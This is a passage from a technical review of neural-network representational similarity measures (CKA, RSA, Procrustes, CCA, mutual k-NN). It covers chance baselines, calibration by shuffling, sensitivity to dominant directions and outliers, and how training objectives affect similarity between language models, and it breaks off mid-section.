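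Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA underestimates similarity when researchers observe only some of the neurons, because the denominator still contains each neuron's product with itself. Their formula gives about 0.40 for two samples of 200 neurons from populations that share a 300-dimensional representation perfectly. This matters most for brain recordings, because researchers can read every neuron in an artificial network.

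### Chance levels of the other scores

Mutual k-NN has a low baseline that does not depend on width. If two representations are unrelated, an input's k neighbours in one model are no more likely than any other inputs to be its neighbours in the second. Each is on the second model's list with probability k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs, so the expected fraction of shared neighbours is k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024 this is 0.0098. Gröger and colleagues derive this value for independent random inputs, but if the baseline comes from shuffling which inputs are paired across the models, the average over shuffles is exactly k/(n − 1) for any data. The experimenter chooses k and can keep it fixed across models whose layers differ in width.

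Gröger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of RSA. Their project page lists it among the scores they expect to inflate with width, but simulations in their paper's appendix show a baseline close to zero at every width. The arithmetic supports the simulations. RSA compares only distances between different inputs, so it leaves out the diagonal of the distance matrix, where each input is compared with itself. The correlation also subtracts each model's average distance. If we shuffle one model's inputs, each pair is equally likely to be matched with any pair in the other model, so the average correlation over all shuffles is exactly 0. Individual shuffles give values somewhat above or below 0.

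The Procrustes baseline grows with d/n in Gröger and colleagues' simulations, as one would expect if a rotation can fit sets of random points in many dimensions onto one another. CCA's average correlation for unrelated data instead peaks when the number of neurons is close to the number of inputs, and falls for wider layers.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they commonly compare many pairs of layers and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. Comparing a 30-layer model with a 20-layer model gives 600 scores, and the highest of 600 chance scores will be above the average chance score. Comparing a deeper model involves more pairs, so it can appear more similar to other models even if it has nothing in common with them.

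Gröger and colleagues show that if chance scores have an average of μ and a spread of σ, the expected maximum over M layer pairs is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where C is a constant. The proof doesn't assume that the pairs are independent, and they aren't, because neighbouring layers resemble each other. The bound grows slowly with M, so how far the maximum rises above μ depends mostly on σ.

In the idealised case of independent normal activations, with 1,024 inputs and widths of 768 and 4,096, chance values of CKA have a standard deviation σ of less than 0.001. The best of 600 pairs would exceed the average by only about 0.002, which is negligible beside a width effect of 0.59. For mutual k-NN with k = 10, if we treat the inputs as independent, the best of 600 pairs would score about 0.013 instead of 0.0098, still far below the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found. In an example on the project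 page with 128 inputs, the layer search adds 0.16 to CKA, but that figure comes from the upper bound and an assumed σ.

Taking the maximum score over layer pairs can inflate it more in real networks. A few inputs with extreme activations can dominate a similarity matrix, which makes chance scores vary more. Layers also differ in effective dimension, so some pairs have a higher baseline, and the maximum favours those pairs. Gröger and colleagues found a sign of this in their language and vision models, where debiased CKA still rose with capability (a correlation of 0.65) until they also calibrated the maximum.

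### Measuring chance by shuffling

Debiasing requires a separate derivation for each score, and it doesn't correct for the layer search. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any score with a known maximum. With 200 shuffles and the usual 5% significance level, it goes as follows:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's activation matrix and recompute the score. Do this 200 times.
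3. Sort all 201 scores, including the original, from lowest to highest. The 191st is the threshold τ.
4. If the original score is at or below τ, the calibrated score is 0. Otherwise it is (score − τ)/(1 − τ), for a score whose maximum is 1.
5. For a p-value, count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the original, add 1 and divide by 201.

The toy case with four inputs shows why raw scores need calibration. The CKA between the two toy models was 0.79. Four inputs have only 24 possible orders, so we can try them all. The average CKA is 0.33. Two orders reach 0.79, the correct one and its reverse, which swaps cat with truck and dog with horse. The p-value is 2/24, or 0.08, and the calibrated score is 0. With so few inputs, a CKA of 0.79 is not evidence that the two models have anything in common.

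Dividing by 1 − τ corrects the part of the width effect that remains when there is a real signal. In the case with a shared signal and private noise, the measured CKA was 0.57 at a width of 768, where the true value was 0.25 and the baseline was 0.43. With the average chance score in place of τ, the formula gives (0.57 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43), which recovers the true value of 0.25. The threshold τ is a little above that average, so calibrated scores are slightly below the true value. Gröger and colleagues found that using the average removed the inflation just as well. Dividing by the standard deviation of the chance scores was less reliable, because the chance distribution of CKA can be lopsided.

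If the reported number is the maximum over many layer pairs, the shuffled scores must be maxima too. Each repetition shuffles the inputs once, applies that shuffle to every layer of the second model, recomputes the score for all layer pairs and keeps the highest. Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the resemblance between layers within a model. Two hundred repetitions give a distribution of chance maxima, from which τ follows as before. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, because at the 5% level about 30 of 600 unrelated pairs would exceed their own thresholds, and the maximum would come from one of them.

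Shuffling the inputs takes little compute. It only reorders the rows and columns of a similarity matrix, so the matrix doesn't have to be rebuilt for CKA, RSA or mutual k-NN. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles of linear CKA take 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card.

They tested the procedure on synthetic data, where they knew whether any similarity existed. They generated unrelated representations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons, from normal distributions and from two distributions with more extreme values (Student-t and Laplace). They used 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of neurons to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The false alarm rate was at most 5% for every combination of sizes. When they added a weak shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength for CKA,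 RSA and mutual k-NN. With 1,024 inputs, calibrated CKA agreed closely with debiased CKA, both with and without a signal.

For the layer search, they built pairs of unrelated models with between 2 and 128 layers each and eight times as many neurons as inputs. In this setting, the width effect alone puts the average CKA at 0.89. The raw maximum rose with the number of layers. Calibrating the score for each pair of layers separately reduced this rise, while calibrating the maximum itself removed it.

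The guarantee on false alarms assumes that any two inputs can be swapped without breaking some other pattern in the data. Several frames from one video, for example, would violate this assumption, so one would have to shuffle within groups or shuffle whole groups. Calibration also doesn't help when the baseline is already close to the maximum. In that case, Gröger and colleagues recommend using more inputs, reducing the number of dimensions or choosing another score.

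### Does width also increase similarity for real?

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, object that intuitions from random matrices may not carry over to trained networks, whose activations are highly structured. They argue that wider models may truly be more alike. On their account, a network represents an object as a weighted sum of directions, one for each of its attributes, such as "tourist attraction" and "transport infrastructure" for the Golden Gate Bridge. A narrow layer has too few dimensions to keep these directions perpendicular, so attributes that two objects don't share still contribute to their dot product. A wider layer reduces this interference, so dot products depend more on the attributes the objects share, which are the same for every model.

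Bangachev and colleagues' evidence comes from sparse autoencoders they trained on the representations of 30 models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each representation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, here 128 out of 16,384. The dictionary's directions were closer to perpendicular in wider models. The models' raw embeddings did not become more perpendicular with width, and the researchers take this to refute the explanation that wide embeddings simply look more like random ones.

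The dictionary result supports the geometric premise, but this is expected, because randomly chosen directions also become more nearly perpendicular as dimensions are added. Their average overlap is about 0.036 in 500 dimensions and 0.015 in 3,000. The dictionary result doesn't show that the extra dimensions make two models more similar. The result for raw embeddings is hard to interpret because CKA subtracts each neuron's mean first. If all inputs share a large common component, their raw dot products can stay high even while the centred ones, which determine the baseline, get smaller.

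The objection to random matrices applies to the formula that gives 0.59 but not to shuffling, which uses the models' actual activations and assumes nothing about their distribution. Gröger and colleagues ran the shuffling check on two families of vision models, DINOv2 and AugReg, whose members share an objective and training data but differ in width. On the same 1,024 images, the threshold τ rose with the combined width of the two models being compared (correlation 0.88). So the chance baseline rises with width in trained networks too.

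This test can't rule out that width also increases real similarity, because τ is computed entirely from shuffled data, and shuffling removes any real similarity. The models in a family also differ in more than width, since larger vision transformers tend to have more layers and be more capable. Raw CKA could rise both because wider models score higher by chance and because their representations are more similar.

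Calibrated scores give some indication of how much of the rise in CKA with width is real. In the case with a planted signal, calibration recovered the true similarity at any width, so a real increase should survive it. For language and vision models, most of the rise in CKA disappeared after calibration. This is evidence against a large real effect of width on CKA in those models. A small effect could be hard to see, because when the baseline is 0.89, the calibration formula multiplies any error in the raw score by about nine.

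Using many more inputs would separate the two explanations more clearly. As long as a few inputs don't dominate the activations, the chance baseline for widths of 768 and 4,096 is at most about 0.02 at 100,000 inputs, but any real increase in similarity from wider layers would remain.

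## Which failures of CKA, RSA and Procrustes remain when there is plenty of data?

With 100,000 inputs, chance contributes almost nothing to the CKA between two ordinary layers. The score can still be 0.91 when half of the variance in each model has no counterpart in the other, because CKA gives most of its weight to the few directions in which activations vary most. More inputs only make the estimate more precise, and debiasing and shuffling don't lower it.

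### A few directions decide CKA

We can describe a representation by its principal directions. Each direction i has an eigenvalue λᵢ, which is proportional to the variance of the activations along it, and a pattern uᵢ, which lists where the n inputs fall along it (scaled to length 1). If the second model has eigenvalues μⱼ and patterns vⱼ, then linear CKA, as Kornblith and colleagues show, is

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²).

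The term (uᵢ · vⱼ)² is the squared correlation between two patterns. It is 1 if the two directions arrange the inputs identically and 0 if they are unrelated. CKA multiplies each squared correlation by both eigenvalues, so a match between two directions with large eigenvalues raises the score far more than a match between two with small ones.

Suppose that each model has one direction with eigenvalue 10 and ten directions with eigenvalue 1. The large direction is the same in both models, and the small ones are unrelated. The numerator of CKA is 10 × 10 = 100 and the denominator is √(100 + 10) × √(100 + 10) = 110, so CKA is 0.91. Procrustes similarity uses the eigenvalues without squaring them, which gives 10/20, or 0.50, the share of the variance that the models have in common. Mean CCA correlation counts all eleven directions equally and gives 1/11, or 0.09.

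If the models instead share the ten small directions and differ in the large one, the scores of CKA and CCA change places:

| What the two models have in common | Linear CKA | Procrustes | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one large direction | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| The ten small directions | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

In each row, the two models share half of their variance. The disagreement gets more extreme with more small directions. With a hundred unrelated small directions instead of ten, the models share only 9% of their variance, but CKA is still 0.50.

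Calibration doesn't help here because it barely changes the score. The effective dimension in the first case is 20²/110, or about 3.6, so the chance baseline with 1,024 inputs is about 0.004.

CKA also makes differences look small near the top of its scale. *AttnDiff* (2026), which proposes a way to recognise language models that derive from one another, uses the fact that 1 − CKA is half the squared distance between the two centred similarity matrices, after each has been scaled to size 1. A CKA of 0.91 therefore corresponds to a distance of 42% of a matrix's size, 0.95 to 32%, and 0.99 to 14%, so going from 0.95 to 0.99 more than halves the distance.

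Trained networks resemble the worked case. In Kornblith and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, the last layer before the output has 64 neurons, but the similarity matrices of two separately trained networks behaved alike there along only about ten directions, the number of classes.

### How much can one delete before CKA notices?

Ding and colleagues tested whether this weighting matters in practice. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model trained on masked prediction, in a version with 768 neurons per layer, and deleted the layer's principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. To see what information was left, they trained a linear classifier (a probe) on the reduced representation to tell positive from negative movie reviews. They judged whether a change was noticeable by comparing it with the distance between two copies of BERT that differed only in their random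 seeds.

| Score | Components deleted before the change exceeds the difference between seeds | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The probe's accuracy on the full representation was 80%, and guessing would give 50%. Keeping only about 23 of the 768 components loses more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, yet by CKA the reduced representation is still as close to the original as a second training run of the same model is. Two models whose CKA reaches the ceiling set by two seeds may therefore still differ in most of the directions that a probe relies on.

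Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations, looks best in the table. But it did badly when Ding and colleagues compared every layer of one BERT model with every layer of another that had a different seed. By this score, the two models' seventh layers were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. By CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 and 10 of the same model. With Procrustes, this was true only for layers four or five apart.

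Ding and colleagues attribute both failures to how the scores weight directions. CKA is barely sensitive to the smaller principal components, while CCA may give them too much weight, although they vary most with the random starting weights.

### A few inputs can decide it too

A dominant direction sometimes comes from a handful of inputs. Nguyen and colleagues computed CKA between all pairs of layers within individual image classifiers of varying width and depth. In the larger networks, long runs of consecutive layers had nearly identical representations by CKA, which appeared as a bright square on the heatmap of scores. They call this pattern the block structure. It also appeared in narrower networks trained on less data, so it depends on a network's size relative to its training set.

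In these layers, a single principal component accounted for most of the variance and stayed almost unchanged from layer to layer. Removing that component made the block structure nearly disappear. A follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), traced the component to a small number of images that look alike and produce much larger activations than the rest. It attributes the block structure in linear CKA entirely to these images.

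A single outlier among about 1,000 inputs can give two otherwise unrelated models a high CKA score. Suppose that 1,000 inputs have activations of length 1, spread evenly over 50 directions that are unrelated between the two models. Each direction has an eigenvalue of 20, and the squares of these eigenvalues add up to 20,000. Add one input with activations of length 20, pointing in a direction of its own in both models. Its eigenvalue is 400, whose square is 160,000. CKA is then about 160,000/180,000, or 0.89, although the two representations share nothing except that the same input is an outlier. Using more inputs dilutes the effect of a single outlier, but ten such outliers in a sample of 10,000 would again give 0.89 if they all pointed the same way. Comparing the score with one from shuffled inputs doesn't reveal the problem, because the outliers line up only when the inputs are correctly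 paired.

High similarity within a block partly reflects real redundancy, though. Nguyen and colleagues could remove some of the layers in a block with little loss of accuracy. The comparison between networks is misleading. Layers outside the block structure were often similar across architectures, whereas the block structure was unique to each trained model. Dominant inputs can therefore raise CKA between layers of one network and lower it between two networks.

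Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far it can fall. They take a representation X, leave a fraction ρ of its points (at most half) where they are, and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the mean of the unmoved points) / (average squared length of all points) × √(effective dimension of X).

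The spectral formula shows why. When c is large, almost all the variation in the altered copy separates the points that moved from those that didn't. CKA then measures how much of the original variation follows that same pattern. Because CKA subtracts the mean, moving all the points but one has the same effect as moving that one point the other way. If the point is one of 10,000, has average length and belongs to a representation with an effective dimension of 10, CKA falls to about 0.0003, even though the other 9,999 points haven't moved relative to one another.

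Davari and colleagues illustrated this with 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved one cube away from the other, linear CKA quickly dropped below 0.2, and so did RBF CKA at the wider bandwidths. They consider this counterintuitive because the distances within each cube stayed the same and the cubes remained separable. But the cubes' centres started only 1.1 apart, while two points in the same cube are typically about 13 apart, so the data began as almost one cloud and ended as two. The drop therefore seems reasonable for a score that depends on all the distances.

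In one experiment, researchers took the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and moved the points of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations fell towards 0, although a single linear classifier still labelled both with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the point for one image among 10,000 also lowered CKA drastically, though the researchers note that it had to be moved relatively far.

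### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce whatever CKA values they chose. They started from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.9% accuracy and continued training it to reproduce its original outputs while matching a target heatmap of CKA values between layers. Whenever accuracy fell by more than a small tolerance, the procedure reduced the weight given to matching the heatmap.

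| Target for the network's own layers | Accuracy (linear CKA) | Accuracy (RBF CKA) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layer as similar as possible | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They could make the heatmap resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot while accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. In another experiment they removed the block structure from wide networks, so that their heatmaps looked like those of a narrow one, again with little change in accuracy. One of the altered networks had achieved its target by pushing a group of images from a single class far away in one direction. This is the same kind of change as in their theorem, though the training goal did not specify it.

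How much this counts against CKA depends on what the score is used for. The altered networks' representations did change, and a score of geometry should reflect that. But a researcher can't infer that two networks work alike from a score that training can move almost anywhere while lowering accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of their transformations may not arise in many applications, but the dominant images in large classifiers show that ordinary training can produce at least one of them.

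### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two photographs with similar pixels will probably get similar activations in the first layers of almost any network, trained or not. Comparing two networks on the same photographs therefore also measures how similar the photographs are to each other. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two versions of an image classifier, both scrambled by adding random noise to every weight. In the first layer, the CKA between the scrambled networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the intact classifier and a version trained further on CIFAR-10.

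That comparison used only 20 images, so some of the 0.99 may be inflation from having few inputs. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by using the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images. They compared 50 pairs of networks with random weights. They also compared a classifier trained on ImageNet with 50 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, expecting these pairs to have similar early layers because both kinds of network need to detect edges and textures. Averaged over the network's blocks of layers, CKA scored only 24% of the trained pairs clearly higher than the random pairs, and RSA only 2%.

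Their remedy is to subtract the part of each similarity matrix that the inputs explain:

1. Compute the similarity matrix K₀ of the raw inputs, such as the images' pixels.
2. For each network, find the multiple of K₀ that best fits its similarity matrix K, and subtract it from K.
3. For CKA, remove the negative eigenvalues that the subtraction can create.
4. Compute CKA or RSA on what remains.

With this correction, the share of trained pairs that stood out rose to 50% for CKA and 25% for RSA. In the third and fourth blocks, corrected CKA identified every trained pair, whereas ordinary CKA identified none. No score worked in deeper blocks. Cui and colleagues suggest that the networks' high-level representations really differ there because the two datasets contain different classes.

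The problem is worst when researchers compare CKA values from different datasets. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, then used text in each language to measure how far that version had moved from the original. A model should change more when its new data differ more from its earlier training data. Ordinary CKA had a rank correlation of −0.23 with the similarity of the languages, so it tended to get the order wrong, while corrected CKA reached 0.72.

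Cui and colleagues expect the correction to give similar conclusions to ordinary CKA when one compares architectures or random seeds on the same data. It barely improved CKA's ability to predict which classifiers would perform similarly on corrupted images (the rank correlation rose from 0.139 to 0.145). It also assumes that the inputs' similarity simply adds to the similarity that the network creates, which becomes less plausible with depth.

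Shuffling can't remove this effect, because both networks receive the same image in the correct pairing but not in the shuffled ones. Comparing against untrained networks is a better control. The problem mainly affects comparisons within one modality, because pixels and words, the inputs to vision and language models, have no such simple similarity matrix in common.

### Low scores between models that share information

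Like the ten small directions in the first table, repeated neurons can produce a low CKA between models with a lot in common. Suppose two models both represent exactly two independent features, whether a photo shows an animal and whether it was taken indoors. Model A has ten identical neurons for the first feature and one for the second, and model B has the reverse. Each model's activations determine the other's exactly. Since ten copies of a neuron multiply that feature's eigenvalue by ten, CKA is (10 × 1 + 1 × 10)/(10² + 1²), or 0.20. Procrustes similarity is 0.57, and CCA is 1. With a hundred copies, CKA falls to 0.02 and Procrustes to 0.20. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can drive CKA to zero.

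Extra activity has a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) compares a k-dimensional representation with a second one that contains an exact rotated copy of it plus strong random activity in many other neurons. When those neurons greatly outnumber the P inputs, CKA is at most about √(k/P). For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this bound is 0.1, roughly the score that shuffled inputs would give, so CKA does not reveal the copy.

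Having more inputs than neurons does not solve the problem. If the ten shared directions all have the same variance and the second model has 1,000 additional directions of that variance, CKA is √(10/1,010), or 0.10, however many inputs we use. This is a failure only if the extra activity is noise. If it responds consistently to the inputs, it is part of what the second model represents, and the low score correctly reflects that most of the second model has no counterpart in the first.

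CKA can also fall because one model stretches the distances between inputs while keeping their order, as when model A's truck moved from 8 to 80 in the toy case. Between model A and its stretched copy, RSA and mutual k-NN are both 1, but CKA is 0.90. Shi and colleagues separate this effect from real disagreement. When both are small, 1 − CKA is approximately the loss from stretching plus half the ratio of the variance of the unexplained differences to the variance of the distances. A single CKA value doesn't show which of the two lowered it, so two models with a CKA below 1 may still agree perfectly on which inputs are closer together than others.

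### What RSA and Procrustes hide

RSA avoids the problem of stretched distances by using ranks, but it shares some of CKA's other weaknesses. If activations along each direction follow a normal distribution, the ordinary correlation between two models' squared distances equals their CKA. In the worked case, this correlation is 0.91 when the models share the large direction and 0.09 when they share the ten small ones. Ranking the distances changes these figures somewhat, but the large direction still determines which inputs are far apart.

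Because RSA uses all pairs, a coarse division of the inputs can produce most of the score. For example, two models may both place animals far from vehicles but have nothing in common in how they arrange the inputs within each group. If the test set is half animals and half vehicles, about half of the pairs consist of one animal and one vehicle, and these pairs fill the upper half of the distance ranking in both models. Even if the order within each half of the ranking is unrelated between the models, the rank correlation is about 0.75, regardless of how many inputs there are. If the groups are far enough apart, CKA and Procrustes both approach 1. Mutual k-NN with 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours would be only about 0.02, because the nearest neighbours of an animal are other animals, and the models disagree on which ones.

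An RSA of 0.75 could thus mean that two models agree moderately about everything, or that they agree perfectly on one distinction and not at all on the rest. Computing RSA separately within each group would tell these cases apart. A significance test that treats each pair of inputs as a separate observation will also greatly overstate significance, because the 523,776 distances among 1,024 inputs are not independent. Moving one input changes 1,023 of them. Shuffling whole inputs, as in calibration, avoids this problem.

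Procrustes weights directions more evenly than CKA, but this causes other failures. It gave 0.50 both times in the first table, so it can't distinguish models that share their main direction from models that share only minor ones. A long tail of small, noisy directions lowers the Procrustes score more than the CKA score, which helps to explain why Procrustes was worse at recognising the same layer in two BERT models with different seeds. Procrustes also gives a lower score to two models that encode the same features with different strengths, as the example with duplicated neurons shows.

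*Contravariance Theory* argues that a high linear CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity. In the worked case, however, a CKA of 0.91 is compatible with a Procrustes similarity of 0.50, so CKA has to be very close to 1 for the implication to be of much use.

### Does any score win overall?

Ding and colleagues compared scores more systematically by measuring how well each one tracks differences in what models can do. They chose the representation with the highest accuracy on some task from a collection as the reference. For each of the others, they computed its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy. A good score should give larger distances where the gap is larger, so they calculated the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

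| What varied between the representations | What they measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer (BERT) | Probe on question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer (BERT) | Probe on movie reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components (BERT) | Probe on movie reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed (BERT) | Sentence pairs in which shared words mislead | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
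| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Sentence pairs that turn on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Sentence pairs that turn on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed and layer (image classifier) | Probe on CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Seed and layer (image classifier) | Probe on house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Seed (image classifier) | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

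CKA is the best score at telling layers apart and clearly the worst at detecting deleted components. Projection-weighted CCA has the opposite strength and weakness, and Ding and colleagues couldn't compute it for the image classifiers because there were fewer inputs than neurons. They favour Procrustes because it is usually close to the best score, but its advantage is small. It averages 0.58 on the language tests, against 0.56 for CKA, and on the image tests CKA is ahead by 0.307 to 0.303. No score predicted well how models with different seeds would handle antonyms, numbers or corrupted images.

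The ranking also depends on which differences a score should detect. When Kornblith and colleagues tested whether a score could match corresponding layers, they treated networks that differed only in their seeds as the same, so any sensitivity to the seed counted as an error. In the fine-tuning experiment, however, models that differed only in their seeds had accuracies ranging from 0 to nearly 60% on the misleading sentence pairs, so a score that ignored the seed would have missed a large difference in behaviour.

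*ReSi*, a benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, addresses this by including several definitions of similarity. It applies 24 measures to 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs, in six tests. Two of the tests use models that differ only in their seeds and check whether a score tracks the differences in their accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three others sort models into groups by how the researchers trained them, and a good score should find more similarity within a group than between groups:

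- One test varies the share of random labels in the training data, from none to all.
- Another adds an artificial clue to the training data that gives away the correct label, and varies how reliable the clue is.
- A third varies how much the researchers altered the training examples to make the models more robust.

The last test checks whether layers of one network become less similar the further apart they are. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues use so many tests because representational similarity has no general ground truth. The shortcut test checks whether a measure detects which features a model uses, so coming first on it doesn't make a measure the best at telling whether two models make the same errors. All the models in *ReSi* were trained or fine-tuned to classify, so its rankings may not carry over to comparisons between a next-token predictor and a model that matches images to captions.

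Agreement between similarity scores is only limited evidence that they are right. For the 64 vision models in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, the average similarity of a pair was highly correlated across linear CKA, CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, and RSA. But linear CKA and RSA both respond to dominant directions and to similarity among the inputs, so they can both be wrong in the same way. In the same study, the link between CKA and differences in the models' accuracy was strong on datasets of one kind of object, varied widely on datasets that mix several kinds, and was consistently weak on specialised images.

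## How similar are models of the same modality when only the objective differs?

For text, Touchent and de la Clergerie's biomedical models come closest to a test of the objective alone. Most other studies changed the data, the network or the training recipe along with the objective, or lacked a baseline from repeated runs.

### Masked and next-token training from one starting point

The 56.5% gap between the two biomedical models corresponds to a linear CKA of 0.44, and the 49.7% gap between the two masked-prediction runs corresponds to a CKA of 0.50. The second score is surprisingly low, since both runs started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same texts in the same order. They differed only in which words were hidden and in dropout, the random switching-off of neurons during training. The ceiling for comparing objectives in this setup is therefore 0.50 rather than 1.

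The overall figures don't show a large difference between layers. Touchent and de la Clergerie divide each layer's gap between objectives by its gap between seeds. The ratio is between 5 and 44 in the lowest eight layers and close to 1 in the rest.

A ratio doesn't show how large the gaps are, but we can estimate them if we assume that the overall figures are plain averages over the model's 22 layers and that the upper 14 layers have the same gap in both comparisons. The lowest eight layers must then account for the whole 6.8-point difference in the averages, so their gaps must differ by about 19 points per layer. If the gap in these layers is nine times as large between objectives as between seeds, their CKA is about 0.98 between seeds and 0.79 between objectives. The upper layers would have a CKA of only about 0.23 in both comparisons.

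The experiment shows that the objective has a clear effect in the lower third of the network. In the upper layers, a ratio near 1 is weak evidence that the objective makes no difference, because two runs with the same objective already have such low similarity there that changing the objective could hardly lower the score further.

Chance may also account for part of these scores. The researchers averaged each text's vectors over its tokens and computed standard CKA on 500 texts, with 768 neurons per layer. With these sizes, random activations that vary equally in every direction would score 0.61. Both measured scores are lower, so the real activations must vary mostly along fewer directions. Without a shuffling test, the actual baseline is unknown. If it were 0.10, calibration would change the scores from 0.50 and 0.44 to 0.45 and 0.37, leaving the difference about the same.

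The margins of error don't capture all the uncertainty in the 6.8-point difference. The 0.7-point margin on the 56.5% reflects only the variation across three samples of test texts. The seed baseline comes from one pair of training runs, and another pair might have been more or less similar.

The effect in the lower layers is easier to trust because a separate experiment supports it. Touchent and de la Clergerie froze some layers during the next-token stage and measured the final model's average score on eight medical tasks:

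| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Masked prediction throughout | 58.9 |
| Next-token stage, all layers free | 61.6 |
| Next-token stage, layers 0–7 frozen | 59.3 |
| Next-token stage, layers 8–14 frozen | 61.2 |

Most of the benefit of the next-token stage disappeared when the lowest layers were frozen. Another 8 billion tokens of masked training didn't remove the difference in representation, and the overall gap changed by only 0.6 points.

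In a larger version of the model, with 350 million parameters instead of 150 million, the gap grew to 67.2%, a CKA of 0.33. If larger models converged whatever their objective, we would expect the gap to shrink. Wider layers can't explain the growth, because width raises the CKA expected by chance. But the larger model also trained on more tokens in the next-token stage (25 billion, against 10 billion for the smaller one), and the overall seed gap for the larger size is missing.

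The reverse experiment took a next-token model, Google's Gemma-3 with 270 million parameters, trained it on masked prediction, and then returned it to next-token prediction. The gap was only 26.3%. The researchers suggest that next-token training erases more of the earlier stage because it gives a training signal at every position, whereas masked training in the final stage gives one at 15% of positions. They call the comparison exploratory because the two models also differ in family and language.

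### Text models trained separately

Models that never shared weights might differ more. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) compares transformers trained for translation, next-token prediction and masked prediction, using projection-weighted CCA distance on every token in 5,000 sentences. At each layer, models with different objectives were much farther apart than models with the same objective but different random starting weights. The translation and masked-prediction models were closer to each other than to the next-token model.

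The paper suggests that the models group this way partly because a next-token model sees only the words before the current one, while the other two see the whole sentence. This difference is hard to remove, because a next-token model that could see the following words would copy the next word instead of predicting it. The effect of the objective therefore includes the effect of which words the model can see.

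The result looks much stronger than the overall CKA gap in the biomedical models, for several possible reasons. The biomedical runs shared their starting weights and both finished on masked prediction. Touchent and de la Clergerie also averaged over whole texts, which can hide differences at individual words. The similarity scores differ too. Ding and colleagues' BERT experiment showed that projection-weighted CCA is especially sensitive to seeds, so the finding that distances between objectives still exceeded those between seeds is more convincing.

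*Look Ahead or Look Around?* (2024) also compares networks of the same size, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text, with either a next-token or a masked objective. On average, the features of different texts were significantly more similar to each other within the masked networks. This result describes each model separately and doesn't compare one model's representations with the other's. It could arise because the masked model adds a large common component to every text's vector. CKA would remove that component by centring, so the two models could still have a high CKA with each other.

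*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) compares independently trained models that share the next-token objective. It computes linear CKA between instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, on 5,000 training and 2,000 test samples from two text datasets. Most pairs had "moderate to high" similarity despite differences in architecture, training data and tuning. Using these scores as a ceiling for models with different objectives would require measuring a masked or contrastive model on the same texts, at comparable layers.

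Comparing matched pairs of masked and next-token models would test the effect of the objective much more directly than comparing models from different companies. Touchent and de la Clergerie mention that Weller and colleagues trained such pairs, with up to 1 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens of text. Switching a model to the other objective for 50 billion tokens did not close the performance gap between the two kinds. The test would need the CKA between the two models in a pair and the CKA between two models that differ only in their seed.

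There is less evidence on contrastive text encoders. Huh and colleagues tested two encoders on colour words, RoBERTa, a masked model, and SimCSE, a version of RoBERTa with further contrastive training. They fitted the distances between 20 colour words in each encoder to a map of how people perceive colours. This compares each encoder with human perception but gives no similarity score between the two encoders, and 20 words would be too few for a reliable one.

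### Diffusion models and next-token models

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was trained to predict the next token. LLaDA was trained as a diffusion model from the start, while Dream-7B is a diffusion model that started from Qwen2.5's weights.

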